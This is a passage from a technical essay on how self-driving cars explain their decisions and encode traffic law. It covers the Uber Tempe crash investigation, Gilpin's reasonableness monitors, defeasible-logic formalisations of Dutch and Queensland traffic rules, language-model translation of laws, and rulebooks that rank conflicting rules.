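to stop, and this car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police calculated that it could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road, which brings the distance down to about 21 metres if the brakes take full effect at once. So when the system detected the emergency, stopping was barely possible even on paper. At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 metres away, and it could have stopped comfortably within Uber's own limits. The bad predictions probably did more harm than the delay.

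The recorded speeds show that the car was already slowing down before the system detected an emergency. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. A witness might reasonably have said that it was braking for the pedestrian, which would have been a plausible explanation but unfaithful to the car's actual reason for slowing.

The software was only one cause. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid or soften the collision. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor supervision of its operators.

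### Rebuilding the explanation from logs

The car produced no explanation of its own, and its system reported no faults during the trip. Uber gave investigators the recorded data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor information. The investigators used the sensor output to work out when each label and prediction changed. They also compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's separate control modules, and timed the operator's glances from video.

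The log shows the predicted path changing with the label, but investigators could not have explained the changes from the log alone. They also had to know that, under Uber's design, the software discarded past positions each time the label changed. The published timeline does not show why the system labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

Still, the explanation was good enough for Uber to act on. The company changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This counterfactual is useful, but it is Uber's claim about its own software.

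### Checking each part against common sense

In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), Leilani Gilpin proposed a car that looks for such problems while driving. She modelled the design on committees in an organisation, whose members check each other's work. Each subsystem, such as vision or lidar, has a "reasonableness monitor" that checks its output and gives reasons for accepting or doubting it. Another program, the synthesizer, settles disagreements. The reasons are mainly for the car's own use, but people can read them too.

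Gilpin's first monitor checks descriptions of a scene. Given "a mailbox crosses the street", it picks out the subject, verb and object. It looks up these words in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, to find the basic type of action or thing each one refers to. Crossing is a kind of movement, and a mailbox is an object. The monitor has a rule that objects can't move by themselves, so it rejects the description. If "in a hurricane" is added, the monitor accepts the description, because a hurricane can push a mailbox.

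This check depends on the accuracy of the database. The monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet listed hamburgers as food and food as an animal. Gilpin wrote 100 descriptions to test the monitor, half of them reasonable, and it misjudged 18. She traced 14 of these errors to ConceptNet and the rest to the program that splits up the sentences.

A second version can also check driving decisions, using rules from the Massachusetts driving handbook. A script extracted 221 rules, which Gilpin cut to 90. This version judged all 24 of her test cases correctly, but these were all simple combinations of a traffic light, a manoeuvre and whether a pedestrian was present. She also asked 100 online workers to rate how convincing 40 of the monitor's explanations were, and the average score was 3.94 out of 5. Like the ratings of CEMA's answers, these scores measure plausibility.

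A monitor sees what a subsystem puts out but not how it got there, so Gilpin calls the monitor's output a justification.

### Settling disagreements

The synthesizer comes in when the monitors' conclusions conflict. Gilpin gave it four goals in order of priority: the passenger's safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency. She implemented only the first. It relies on a definition of a threat, which says that an object $x$ is a threat at moment $s$ if it is moving, near the car and large:

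$$\text{threat}(x,s) \iff \text{moving}(x,s) \land \text{near}(x,s) \land \text{large}(x,s).$$

The passenger counts as safe if the car keeps the same velocity $v$ from one moment $s$ to the next moment $t$ and there is no threat at either:

$$\text{velocity}(v,s) \land \text{velocity}(v,t) \land \neg\exists x\,[\text{threat}(x,s) \lor \text{threat}(x,t)] \Rightarrow \text{safe}.$$

The synthesizer breaks the goal into these conditions and checks each one against the reasons from the monitors. This produces a tree of arguments that an engineer, or a lawyer in court, could query afterwards. They could also ask what would have followed if one of the reasons had been different.

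None of the four goals mentions people outside the car. The synthesizer treats a pedestrian only as a large moving object that might endanger the passenger, but in Tempe the pedestrian was the one in danger. A rule that depends on size could also overlook a small child.

### The Tempe sequence, run again

Gilpin recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran her system on the resulting log.

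First, the system turned each subsystem's output into a simple description. The vision subsystem had labelled the same object variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and unknown. Lidar had detected something large and moving. The subsystem for braking, steering and power, which Gilpin calls tactics, had kept the car going fast and straight for ten seconds.

The monitors then checked these descriptions. The vision monitor found nothing in its database to connect the three labels except that they were in the same place. It rated the labels unreasonable and recommended giving them less weight, but kept the information that something was there. The lidar monitor rated its detection reasonable and recommended avoiding the object. The tactics monitor rated the car's steady driving reasonable and recommended continuing.

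The car couldn't both continue and avoid the object, so the synthesizer checked the safety goal. The safety condition failed because the lidar data showed a moving object that was near and large enough to be a threat. The synthesizer prioritized the lidar data and produced the conclusion, "The best option is to veer and slow down." It also reported that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly and that the vision labels were inconsistent.

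The demonstration doesn't match the real crash very well. Gilpin worked from the NTSB's preliminary report, and she supplied the changing vision labels herself. In the final report, every label after the first came from lidar, so the real car did not have the disagreement between unreliable vision and dependable lidar that her synthesizer resolved. CARLA also could not simulate a person pushing a bicycle, so she altered the lidar data by hand to make the object longer.

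Part of the idea could still work despite this problem. Gilpin's lidar component uses raw distance measurements, which might have shown something crossing the road regardless of how it was labelled. A monitor could also have noticed that the labels were switching back and forth from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, when there was still room to stop. But Gilpin analysed the log after the simulation had finished, so her test does not show how early the warning would have come in a moving car, or whether acting on it would have saved Herzberg.

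### A test with planted mistakes

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a collection of sensor data from drives in Boston and Singapore. People had already corrected its labels, so she added mistakes. In each frame, she randomly picked about half of the objects and gave them either a wrong label or a slightly wrong size. In one example, she relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and the monitor flagged the label because the object was too tall for a cone.

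The test covered 18,538 labelled objects, and the results are averages over ten runs. With the monitors alone, the system was right about 85.6% of the objects. Always trusting one arbitrarily chosen subsystem raised this to 88.9%, and using the synthesizer's safety goal raised it to 93.5%. The errors with the safety goal were false alarms (4.8%) and missed mistakes (1.7%).

False alarms matter here because Uber delayed the brakes to avoid them. If about half of the objects were labelled correctly to begin with, then 4.8% of the total is nearly 10% of the correct ones. At that rate, the system would raise six or seven false alarms in one of Gilpin's sample frames, which has 69 labelled objects, even if every label were right. She kept the size errors small to make the test hard, and writes that with much larger ones both kinds of error would approach zero. It isn't obvious why bigger mistakes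 elsewhere would stop the system from flagging correct labels.

The test also used single frames, so it did not include mistakes that develop over several seconds, as in Tempe. Including them would have required Gilpin to track each object through the video. Three years later, in her slides for a talk, *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin still listed the lack of real failure data as a problem. She noted that researchers can't ethically drive into dangerous situations to collect it.

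### Does the car need to explain itself?

Henry Prakken, a legal scholar and computer scientist, thought in 2017 that a car had little need to explain its decisions. His paper *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, which is mainly about rules and exceptions in Dutch law, compares driverless cars with software that helps lawyers and officials. Such software has to explain and justify its conclusions, often because somebody is arguing the other side. A car has no opponent to persuade on the road and mainly has to behave acceptably, so Prakken thought a black-box system may be less of a problem there. If the car does something illegal, a court may need an explanation, but he argued that a log file might be enough to provide one.

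The Tempe crash largely supports his point. Investigators explained it in detail from the car's records, even though the car could not explain its own decisions. The investigation took 20 months and required a specialist agency and Uber's cooperation. US law also bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, so a court hearing such a case would need the underlying records and experts to interpret them. Gilpin's tree of arguments might make that easier. But a company that designs the synthesizer also chooses which reasons it records, so the other side in court would presumably still want the raw log.

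The case for self-explanation is stronger before a crash than after one. Prakken himself observes that people will often be unable to check or override an autonomous system's decision. If nobody can check it in time, that is a good argument for having the car check it. In Tempe, the alternating labels were available seconds before the impact, but a log reviewed afterward could not protect the pedestrian.

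It is less clear whether the check has to involve reasons. Uber's remedy was to keep an object's past positions, which involved no reasons. Volvo's own emergency braking didn't involve reasons either, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but it suggests that a simple independent safeguard could have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the impact speed.

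The companies said they switched off Volvo's system because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them, and because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. A car with two systems that can disagree needs a way to choose between them. A fixed rule, such as following whichever system brakes harder, might be enough for an emergency stop, though it would cause more false alarms. Gilpin's approach is more useful when part of a subsystem's output is wrong but another part is worth keeping, such as when it detects a real object but labels it incorrectly. Her tests make this plausible, but no one has yet shown it with a car in traffic.

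### What the law requires

The main legal texts are closer to Prakken's position, because they require records but little explanation from the car. UN Regulation No. 157, the 2020 regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, requires cars to record events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. Each entry has a date and time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver overriding the steering.

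In a crash like the one in Tempe, this record would show that the system was driving until the operator took the wheel. It would not have to include the changing labels or the predicted paths, so investigators would still depend on the company's own logs for those.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, has a similar list of events. It adds the car's requests to a remote operator and the operator's input, which would at least show that a person elsewhere had played a part. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to an explanation, but that right covers decisions about people in areas such as recruitment and credit, and the Act leaves vehicle safety mostly to separate legislation. Someone injured by a driverless car could not use Article 86 to find out why it failed to stop.

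Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves much of the detail to later regulations. It allows the government to make a company collect and share information as a condition of putting a self-driving car on the road. If the government investigates, it can demand information from the company and interviews with its staff. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like the NTSB, look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

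## Dutch traffic law written as logical rules

To decide whether a driverless car acted lawfully, a court has to work out what the law required of the car at that moment. One rule may impose a duty, another may remove it, and a police officer at the roadside may override both. Prakken's 2017 paper, in which he argued that a log file might be a sufficient explanation, is mainly about this problem. He went through Dutch traffic law to see how much of it a programmer could write as logic.

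Most of the rules come from the Road Traffic Act 1994, a statute, and the Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990, which rank below it and contain the detailed rules. Prakken found the regulations well suited to logic. They are short compared with tax or immigration law, they rarely change, and they mostly specify what drivers should do in a given situation. They also include rules for resolving many of their own conflicts, such as that temporary signs take priority over permanent ones and that the lower of two conflicting speed limits applies.

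### An officer in a traffic jam

Prakken's worked example uses a few articles of the regulations. Article 3 requires drivers to keep right as much as possible. Article 13 removes that duty in a motorway traffic jam. Article 82 requires road users to obey authorised officials such as police officers, and Article 84 gives officials' instructions priority over signs and rules.

Suppose a car is in a motorway jam, and an officer is waving all traffic into the right-hand lane because of a crash further on. The left lane is moving faster. To work out the car's duty, let $k$ stand for keeping to the right-hand lane and $[O]$ for "it is obligatory that". The articles become

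$$
\begin{aligned}
r_3 &: \text{public road} \Rightarrow [O]k \\
r_{13} &: \text{motorway jam} \Rightarrow \neg[O]k \\
r_{82} &: \text{officer signals } k \Rightarrow [O]k
\end{aligned}
$$

The arrow $\Rightarrow$ marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or fact defeats it. The rules are ranked $r_{82} > r_{13} > r_3$. Rule $r_{82}$ ranks highest because of Article 84, and $r_{13}$ ranks above $r_3$ because of the standard legal principle that a specific rule takes priority over a general one.

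In ordinary logic, $r_3$ and $r_{13}$ would contradict each other in every jam. In defeasible logic, a conclusion stands if at least one applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is weaker than some applicable rule that supports it. Here all three rules apply. Articles 3 and 82 support the duty to keep right, and Article 13 opposes it. Article 13 is stronger than Article 3 but weaker than Article 82, so the car must keep right. Without the officer, Article 82 would not apply and the car could use either lane.

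A program could turn this derivation into an answer for a passenger: "We have to keep right because a police officer is directing traffic there. In a jam we could normally use either lane, but an officer's instructions come before that rule." This is a contrastive explanation of why the car is not in the faster lane, and it includes the overridden rule. It always justifies the lane choice, but it is a faithful explanation only if the car used the derivation to choose its lane.

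### Compiling the exceptions

The other method is to write every exception into the rule itself, so that no ranking is necessary. Prakken calls this compiling. For the same example, it gives these rules:

- **Article 3:** on a public road, keep right, unless there is an exception to Article 3.
- **Exceptions to Article 3:** there is a motorway jam, or an officer signals drivers to leave the right-hand lane.
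- **Article 13:** in a motorway jam, there is no duty to keep right, unless there is an exception to Article 13.
- **Exception to Article 13:** an officer signals drivers to keep right.
- **Article 82:** do what an officer signals.

The jam is an exception to Article 3, and the officer's signal is an exception to Article 13, so neither article applies. Only Article 82 still applies, and it requires the car to keep right.

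The duty is the same as before, but the explanation is different: "We have to keep right because an officer signalled us to. Article 3 doesn't apply in a jam, and Article 13 doesn't apply when an officer tells drivers to keep right." If the passenger asks why the officer's signal matters more than the jam, the car can't answer from these rules. The exception for officers comes from Article 84, but the rules don't show this unless the programmer noted the source of each exception.

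The exception to Article 13 above differs from Prakken's, which covers an officer signalling drivers *not* to keep right. A driver with no duty to keep right can obey that signal and leave the lane, so it does not conflict with Article 13. An officer's order to keep right does conflict with it, but Prakken's list has no exception for that order. Under his compiled rules, the car in the example would both have a duty to keep right and not have one. He meant the rules only as a sketch, but they show how easily a person can get an exception wrong, even with three articles. He recommends writing the ranked version first and having a program compile it.

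He compiles the exceptions into each rule because engineers need to link a piece of the car's design to a piece of law. Suppose they want the car to pick the fastest lane in a jam. With ranked rules, they cannot tell from Article 13 alone whether this is legal, because a higher-ranked rule might forbid it. A compiled Article 13 includes all its exceptions. But each list of exceptions has to be complete, and a new rule may mean changing many lists.

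Both methods require knowing which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Article 54 tells drivers who are turning, reversing or changing lanes to give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the usual rules on who goes first. The legislation did not settle this conflict, so the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Article 54 takes precedence.

### Overtaking in Queensland

Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues applied the ranked method to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). They used defeasible deontic logic, which combines defeasible rules with operators for obligation $[O]$, prohibition $[F]$ and permission $[P]$. Forbidding an action means requiring the driver not to do it, so $[F]a$ means $[O]\neg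 a$.

Besides defeasible rules, the logic also has strict rules and defeaters, which the team illustrates with motorbikes. A strict rule, such as $\text{motorbike} \rightarrow \text{vehicle}$, has no exceptions. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Suppose a defeasible rule lets motorbikes "edge filter", or ride along the edge of the road past slow traffic. A defeater for riders without an open licence would block the conclusion that they may edge filter, but it would not prove that they are forbidden to.

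Finally, a superiority relation ranks the rules that conflict. If vehicles in general may not edge filter but motorbikes may, ranking the motorbike rule higher settles the matter in the motorbike's favour. (The paper gives the opposite result for this example, apparently by mistake.)

Queensland's rule 140 says that a driver must not overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In this logic, it becomes a prohibition and a stronger permission:

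$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{140} &: \ \Rightarrow [F]\,\text{overtake} \\
r_{140e} &: \text{clear view} \land \text{can safely overtake} \Rightarrow [P]\,\text{overtake} \\
&\quad r_{140e} > r_{140}
\end{aligned}
$$

The prohibition has no conditions, so it applies by default. Rule 141, on passing a vehicle on its left, has the same structure, with one prohibition and seven permissions for cases such as a vehicle turning right.

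Bhuiyan and colleagues translated the rules by hand, and their translation also seems to contain a small error. The law lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on its left if this is safe. The published formula allows this only if the driver can pass safely "in a marked lane", a condition that the law attaches to a different exception. A car following the formula could wait behind a stopped vehicle that the law allows it to pass.

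To test the rules, the team built a program that checks whether an overtaking manoeuvre is legal and gives the reason if it is not. They designed 40 manoeuvres in eight traffic scenarios. Sixteen were clearly legal or clearly illegal, and 24 were borderline. Ordinary drivers and experts then judged the same manoeuvres. In the clear cases, they agreed with the program's verdict 84% of the time and with its reasons 86% of the time. In the borderline cases, they agreed with each about 59% of the time.

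The team takes the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases were indeed borderline. That may be true, but tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement on whether a case was legal or illegal, so these drivers' answers give little support to the program's borderline verdicts. The 84% is also lower than one would hope for in cases designed to be obvious. The disagreement doesn't show whether the program or the drivers were wrong, because there were no official answers to compare against. As the team points out, only Australia's courts can say authoritatively what the rules mean.

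### Words that no list can finish

In the borderline cases, it was hard to judge whether words such as "safely" applied. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) write in another paper that a car can hardly follow phrases such as "clear view" and "safely overtake" without further interpretation. In the formula for rule 140, "can safely overtake" is a label that is either true or false. Something outside the logic has to decide which, for example by comparing a distance with a threshold.

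The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this problem in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this property of words open texture. He thought lawmakers could not avoid open texture, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined.

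Lon Fuller replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) with the example of a working military truck that some people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. A driverless car can face both uncertainty about what a word covers, as with Hart's roller skates, and possible exceptions to a rule that clearly applies, as with Fuller's truck.

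Even a word as ordinary as "vehicle" can cause driving errors if people define it differently. In a paper on German traffic law in the same workshop proceedings, Lukas Westhofen and colleagues imagine a car that keeps too little distance from rail vehicles because the engineer who labelled the training data and the legal expert had different ideas of what a vehicle is.

The most open-ended rule in Prakken's study is Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions. It also creates an unwritten exception to every rule in the regulations, because a driver must not follow a rule if doing so would cause danger. Its priority over those rules is easy to express in logic, because a statute overrides a regulation. But nobody can list in advance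 everything that might be dangerous. And if waiting would impede traffic while moving off would endanger someone, Article 5 forbids both, and its wording gives neither prohibition priority.

In 2015, police in California stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. California has a similar rule that forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, unless the low speed is "necessary for safe operation" or has certain other justifications. Driving below the speed limit was no defence because, as Prakken explains, a 35 mph limit forbids going faster but does not permit every lower speed. The legality of the car's speed therefore depended on whether 24 mph was "necessary", another open-textured word.

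Prakken thinks engineers can deal with some of these words by choosing a policy that stays well within the law. A Dutch driver must stop at a yellow light unless the car is too close to stop reasonably. An engineer could have the car stop whenever this takes braking of no more than 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, that means stopping if the light is at least

$$\frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 32 \text{ metres}$$

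away, plus an allowance for reaction time. The engineer does not have to say everything that "reasonably" means. Prakken suggests that government and industry could agree on such standards together, perhaps drawing on the guidelines insurers use among themselves. This is harder for Article 5, because caution is not always the safe choice legally. Google chose a low speed to avoid causing danger and ended up impeding traffic.

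### Running a red light lawfully

Dutch law has a general principle that people may break a criminal rule if this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. In Prakken's example, a driver taking a badly wounded passenger to hospital may go through a red light at an empty junction if it is safe to do so and the passenger needs to reach hospital that quickly.

The exception is simple to write as a formula, since a rule $\text{necessary}(a) \Rightarrow [P]a$ can rank above the duty to stop. To apply it, the car would have to determine how badly hurt the passenger is, whether an ambulance would be quicker and whether the junction is clear. Its sensors might help with the last question. A passenger who is only late could also lie about being in danger of dying. This looks like a good case for remote assistance, although the assistant would have to judge the injury quickly, from a camera and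 a conversation.

Dutch courts also seem to rarely accept claims of exceptional circumstances. Prakken found that liability for traffic offences depends mostly on whether someone broke a rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed. An engineer who lets a car declare an emergency would be relying on a defence that may well fail.

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and engineers can build in this exception without listing its cases. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) considers a rule that a car must not hit anyone from behind. A car cannot obey this rule if a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of its own. The paper instead proposes that the car must not deliberately bring about such a collision. In this logic, a car deliberately brings about an outcome only if the outcome could have been different, so an unavoidable collision does not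 break the rule. But this exception applies only when the car cannot obey, so it does not settle whether the car at the red light should stop, because that car is able to.

### Translating the law with language models

Since Prakken wrote, most research on formal traffic law has used temporal logic, which can express rules about the order and timing of events. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe versions of it for German motorways and junctions. One type, signal temporal logic, also measures how close a car came to breaking a rule. They note that encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a small part. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, focus on exceptions, including manoeuvres in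 which a car has to break a rule to be safe.

Language models might reduce the work of translating traffic law into logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, that used GPT-4 to turn traffic rules into temporal logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to translate legal texts into defeasible deontic logic, which Bhuiyan's team also used.

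The most detailed recent test on traffic law is by Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*. They had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The model identifies who must do what and when, describes the scene in ordinary words, writes the code and explains it briefly. Describing the scene matters because laws leave so much out. For example, a rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake depends on the reader knowing that the line separates two directions of traffic.

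By the team's assessment, this method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. When the model was given 19 worked examples instead, it translated 12 correctly, or 11 when the rules were first rewritten in simplified, more logical English. With only 20 rules, these differences are small. All the methods correctly translated a ruling that drivers may not cross the line to identify an offender who has done no harm. They all failed on a rule that allows a pedestrian crossing the road to trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. That rule is about what someone may assume, which is hard to express as a duty or permission.

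GPT-4.1 is well behind today's models, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. But some of the problems Zin and colleagues found have little to do with the model's ability. GPT-4.1 translated vague terms into labels such as "safe distance" without specifying what distance is safe, just as Bhuiyan's team had done by hand. A better model could suggest a number, but somebody with authority would still have to approve it. GPT-4.1 also captured many exceptions introduced by "unless", but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority. Zin's team suggests adding a layer of defeasible logic to do this.

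Checking the translations is another problem. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) uses nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to formalize provisions of EU law, and compares the decisions that the resulting versions encode. This approach seems sensible for traffic law too. The error in Queensland's rule 141 is hard to spot in the formula, but testing the formula on a vehicle stopped on a road without marked lanes would reveal it.

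Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, use a small language model instead of formal logic to derive a car's duties and prohibitions from 310 provisions of Chinese law. They label each provision with the features of the scenes it covers, such as a junction or a work zone. When all of a provision's labels match the current scene, the system retrieves it, and the model extracts what the car must and must not do. The results were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely their wording matched hand-written answers. The system scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the best scores for other methods were 0.36 and 0.39.

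These scores measure shared words, so they do not directly show whether the results are legally correct. The system also sorts everything into duties and prohibitions, which leaves no obvious place for a permission such as Article 13. In a Dutch traffic jam, it might well retrieve both articles and still output a duty to keep right.

### Three ways to build a law-abiding car

Prakken compares three designs for getting a car to obey the law. In the first, which he calls regimentation, engineers guarantee lawful behaviour in advance by checking the design against a formal model of the law. The car never uses the model. This gives the strongest assurance, but only for situations the engineers can foresee, and a car on public roads will also encounter unforeseen ones. If a passenger asks why the car kept right, the engineers can cite the legal article behind that part of the design, provided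 they recorded the link.

A car could instead reason about the law while driving. It could then produce derivations like the one for the traffic jam, and they would be faithful as long as the car acted on them. But it would recognise only the exceptions that someone had written down. Prakken considered having the car reason from past court cases, as some legal software does, but rejected the idea. Such software mostly helps lawyers argue one side of a dispute, whereas a car needs a clear answer. Dutch case law on traffic accidents is also too varied to provide many clear answers.

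The remaining option is to train the car on many examples. It may then handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but engineers can test its behaviour without being able to guarantee it. The car also can't show a passenger a logical derivation of its decisions.

He argues that all three designs need a formal version of the law. Even engineers who train a car have to know what counts as lawful before they can test it, and working that out from ranked rules takes reasoning. The argument works well for rules like Articles 3 and 13, but a formal version of Article 5 would contain little more than the word "danger", so testers would still have to use their own judgement.

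### Guided or governed by rules

Whatever the design, Prakken thinks a car should be rule-guided rather than rule-governed: the law should be one influence on its behaviour, alongside social conventions, the purpose of the trip and common sense, which can sometimes override the law. His examples are driving slightly over the limit when all the cars in a line are doing so, and making a forbidden lane change to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming.

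Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, built a similar program, with 313 Prolog rules based on the UK Highway Code. The car sends the program its beliefs about the scene and its intended actions. The program returns actions labelled "must" if the law requires them, or "should" if the Code only recommends them, and the car makes the final decision. In very poor visibility, for instance, the car must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights.

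The program leaves some of the hardest choices to the car. The Code ranks police officers above signs, but Collenette and colleagues did not include that ranking or check for conflicts. If an officer waved the car through a red light, the program could presumably produce two contradictory "musts". Most of its rules also apply only in normal driving, with a few for emergencies. The car has to classify the situation itself, so the program cannot help it decide whether a wounded passenger makes the trip an emergency.

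Prakken's analysis weakens the case for letting a car override the law. He points out that the law usually has a general exception for cases where there is a good ethical reason to break a traffic rule, as with the drive to hospital. A car that ran the red light there would still be following the law as a whole. That leaves cases such as speeding with the traffic, for which there is no obvious legal exception. "Everyone else was doing it" may accurately explain why the car sped, but it is a weak justification. It is even weaker for a company than for a driver, because the company would be deciding in advance that thousands of cars will break the law.

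A car that treats every rule as absolute will get stuck or hold up traffic. A reasonable compromise is for the car to work out its legal duty first and, if it departs from that duty, record which rule it broke and why. Investigators could then tell a deliberate exception from a mistake.

At a Chinese driving competition, Jian and colleagues monitored 20 automated driving systems from research institutions on real roads with simulated traffic. They found that 85% of the systems illegally crossed or straddled lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. The scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday driving. The team suspects that many systems treat other road users simply as objects to avoid and don't represent who has priority. If so, the violations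 did not result from weighing the law against other concerns. The team says future systems will need a way to handle justified departures from the rules.

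## Crossing a solid line to pass a stopped van

A planner that treats every rule as absolute leaves the car stuck behind a van stopped beside a solid line. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that retrieves the traffic rules for the current scene and removes every manoeuvre that would break any of them, so it disables lane changes for overtaking in a no-passing zone. Researchers have been trying to program an exception for cases like the van since at least 2012.

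### An early rule for breaking the rule

In *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), of the French research institute INRIA, considered how a small driverless vehicle called the CyCab could get past a truck unloading furniture. The lane had a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other.

They described the scene with an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Theirs included cars, motions, lanes, lines and pavements. They then wrote inference rules to work out the car's next move. Under one rule, the car illegally crosses the line into the next lane if it has stopped behind another vehicle, the next lane is clear and the car's "driver emotion" is "Nervous".

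The program's "emotion" only records whether the car has waited long enough. When the researchers set it to "Nervous", the program concluded that the car should move into the opposite lane. When they set it to "Relaxed", the car stayed behind the stopped vehicle.

A car acting on this rule could faithfully explain that it crossed the line because it had waited long enough behind a stopped truck and the next lane was clear. But Morignot and Nashashibi had entered most of these facts by hand, including which lanes were clear and which moves were illegal. They did not say how long the car should wait before it counts as nervous, which they considered a question for psychologists. They acknowledged that the program could not represent uncertainty, such as a lane that is probably clear, and they had not yet installed it on a vehicle.

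The rule has other gaps. A queue at a red light meets the same conditions as an unloading truck, so the car could pull out and pass the queue. A similar rule lets the car drive onto the pavement without requiring the pavement to be clear. An engineer could add a condition for each gap, but the list would keep growing, like the compiled exceptions in Dutch traffic law.

### Scoring and ranking the rules

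In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, described a method called a rulebook. It scores how badly each possible outcome breaks each rule and ranks the rules by importance, rather than listing the situations in which a car may break a rule.

An outcome $x$ includes the movements of everyone in the scene as well as the car's own trajectory. If $\Xi$ is the set of possible outcomes, a rule is a function

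$$r : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\geq 0}.$$

A score of $r(x) = 0$ means the outcome fully complies with the rule, and a higher score means a worse breach. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. If the limit is 45 km/h, four seconds of speeding with a peak of 50 km/h would score $4 \times 5 = 20$ by the second method. If any speeding scored 1 instead, the rule would not discourage a car that had to exceed the limit from going much faster than necessary.

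The ranking is a preorder, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. One rule can rank above another, the two can share a rank, or they can be incomparable, meaning the preorder does not rank them against each other.

Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better:

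$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

If the rules are ranked in a single order from most to least important, the method works like alphabetical order. The car compares its options on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. The method does not rule out any outcome in advance, so the car can still choose the least bad option when every option breaks a rule.

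The team planned paths past a stationary vehicle for its research car, a Renault Zoe, using two rankings of driving rules. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. When lane keeping ranked higher, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed. Being blocked ranked as worse than either breach in both cases, so the car would not wait behind the vehicle.

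### A worked example

Suppose a van blocks the lane, a cyclist is riding past it, and the oncoming lane is clear. The car can wait until the van leaves, pass with wide clearance, or pass close to the cyclist. The scores in this table are invented.

| Rule and score | Wait | Wide pass | Close pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision: speed at impact (m/s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance: shortfall from 1.5 m to the cyclist (m) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
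| Solid line: distance over the line (m) | 0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Progress: delay (s) | 180 | 8 | 6 |

Here are two possible rankings:

- **Line over progress:** no collision > clearance > solid line > progress
- **Progress over line:** no collision > clearance > progress > solid line

All three trajectories tie on collisions, and the close pass then loses on clearance under both rankings. That leaves waiting and the wide pass.

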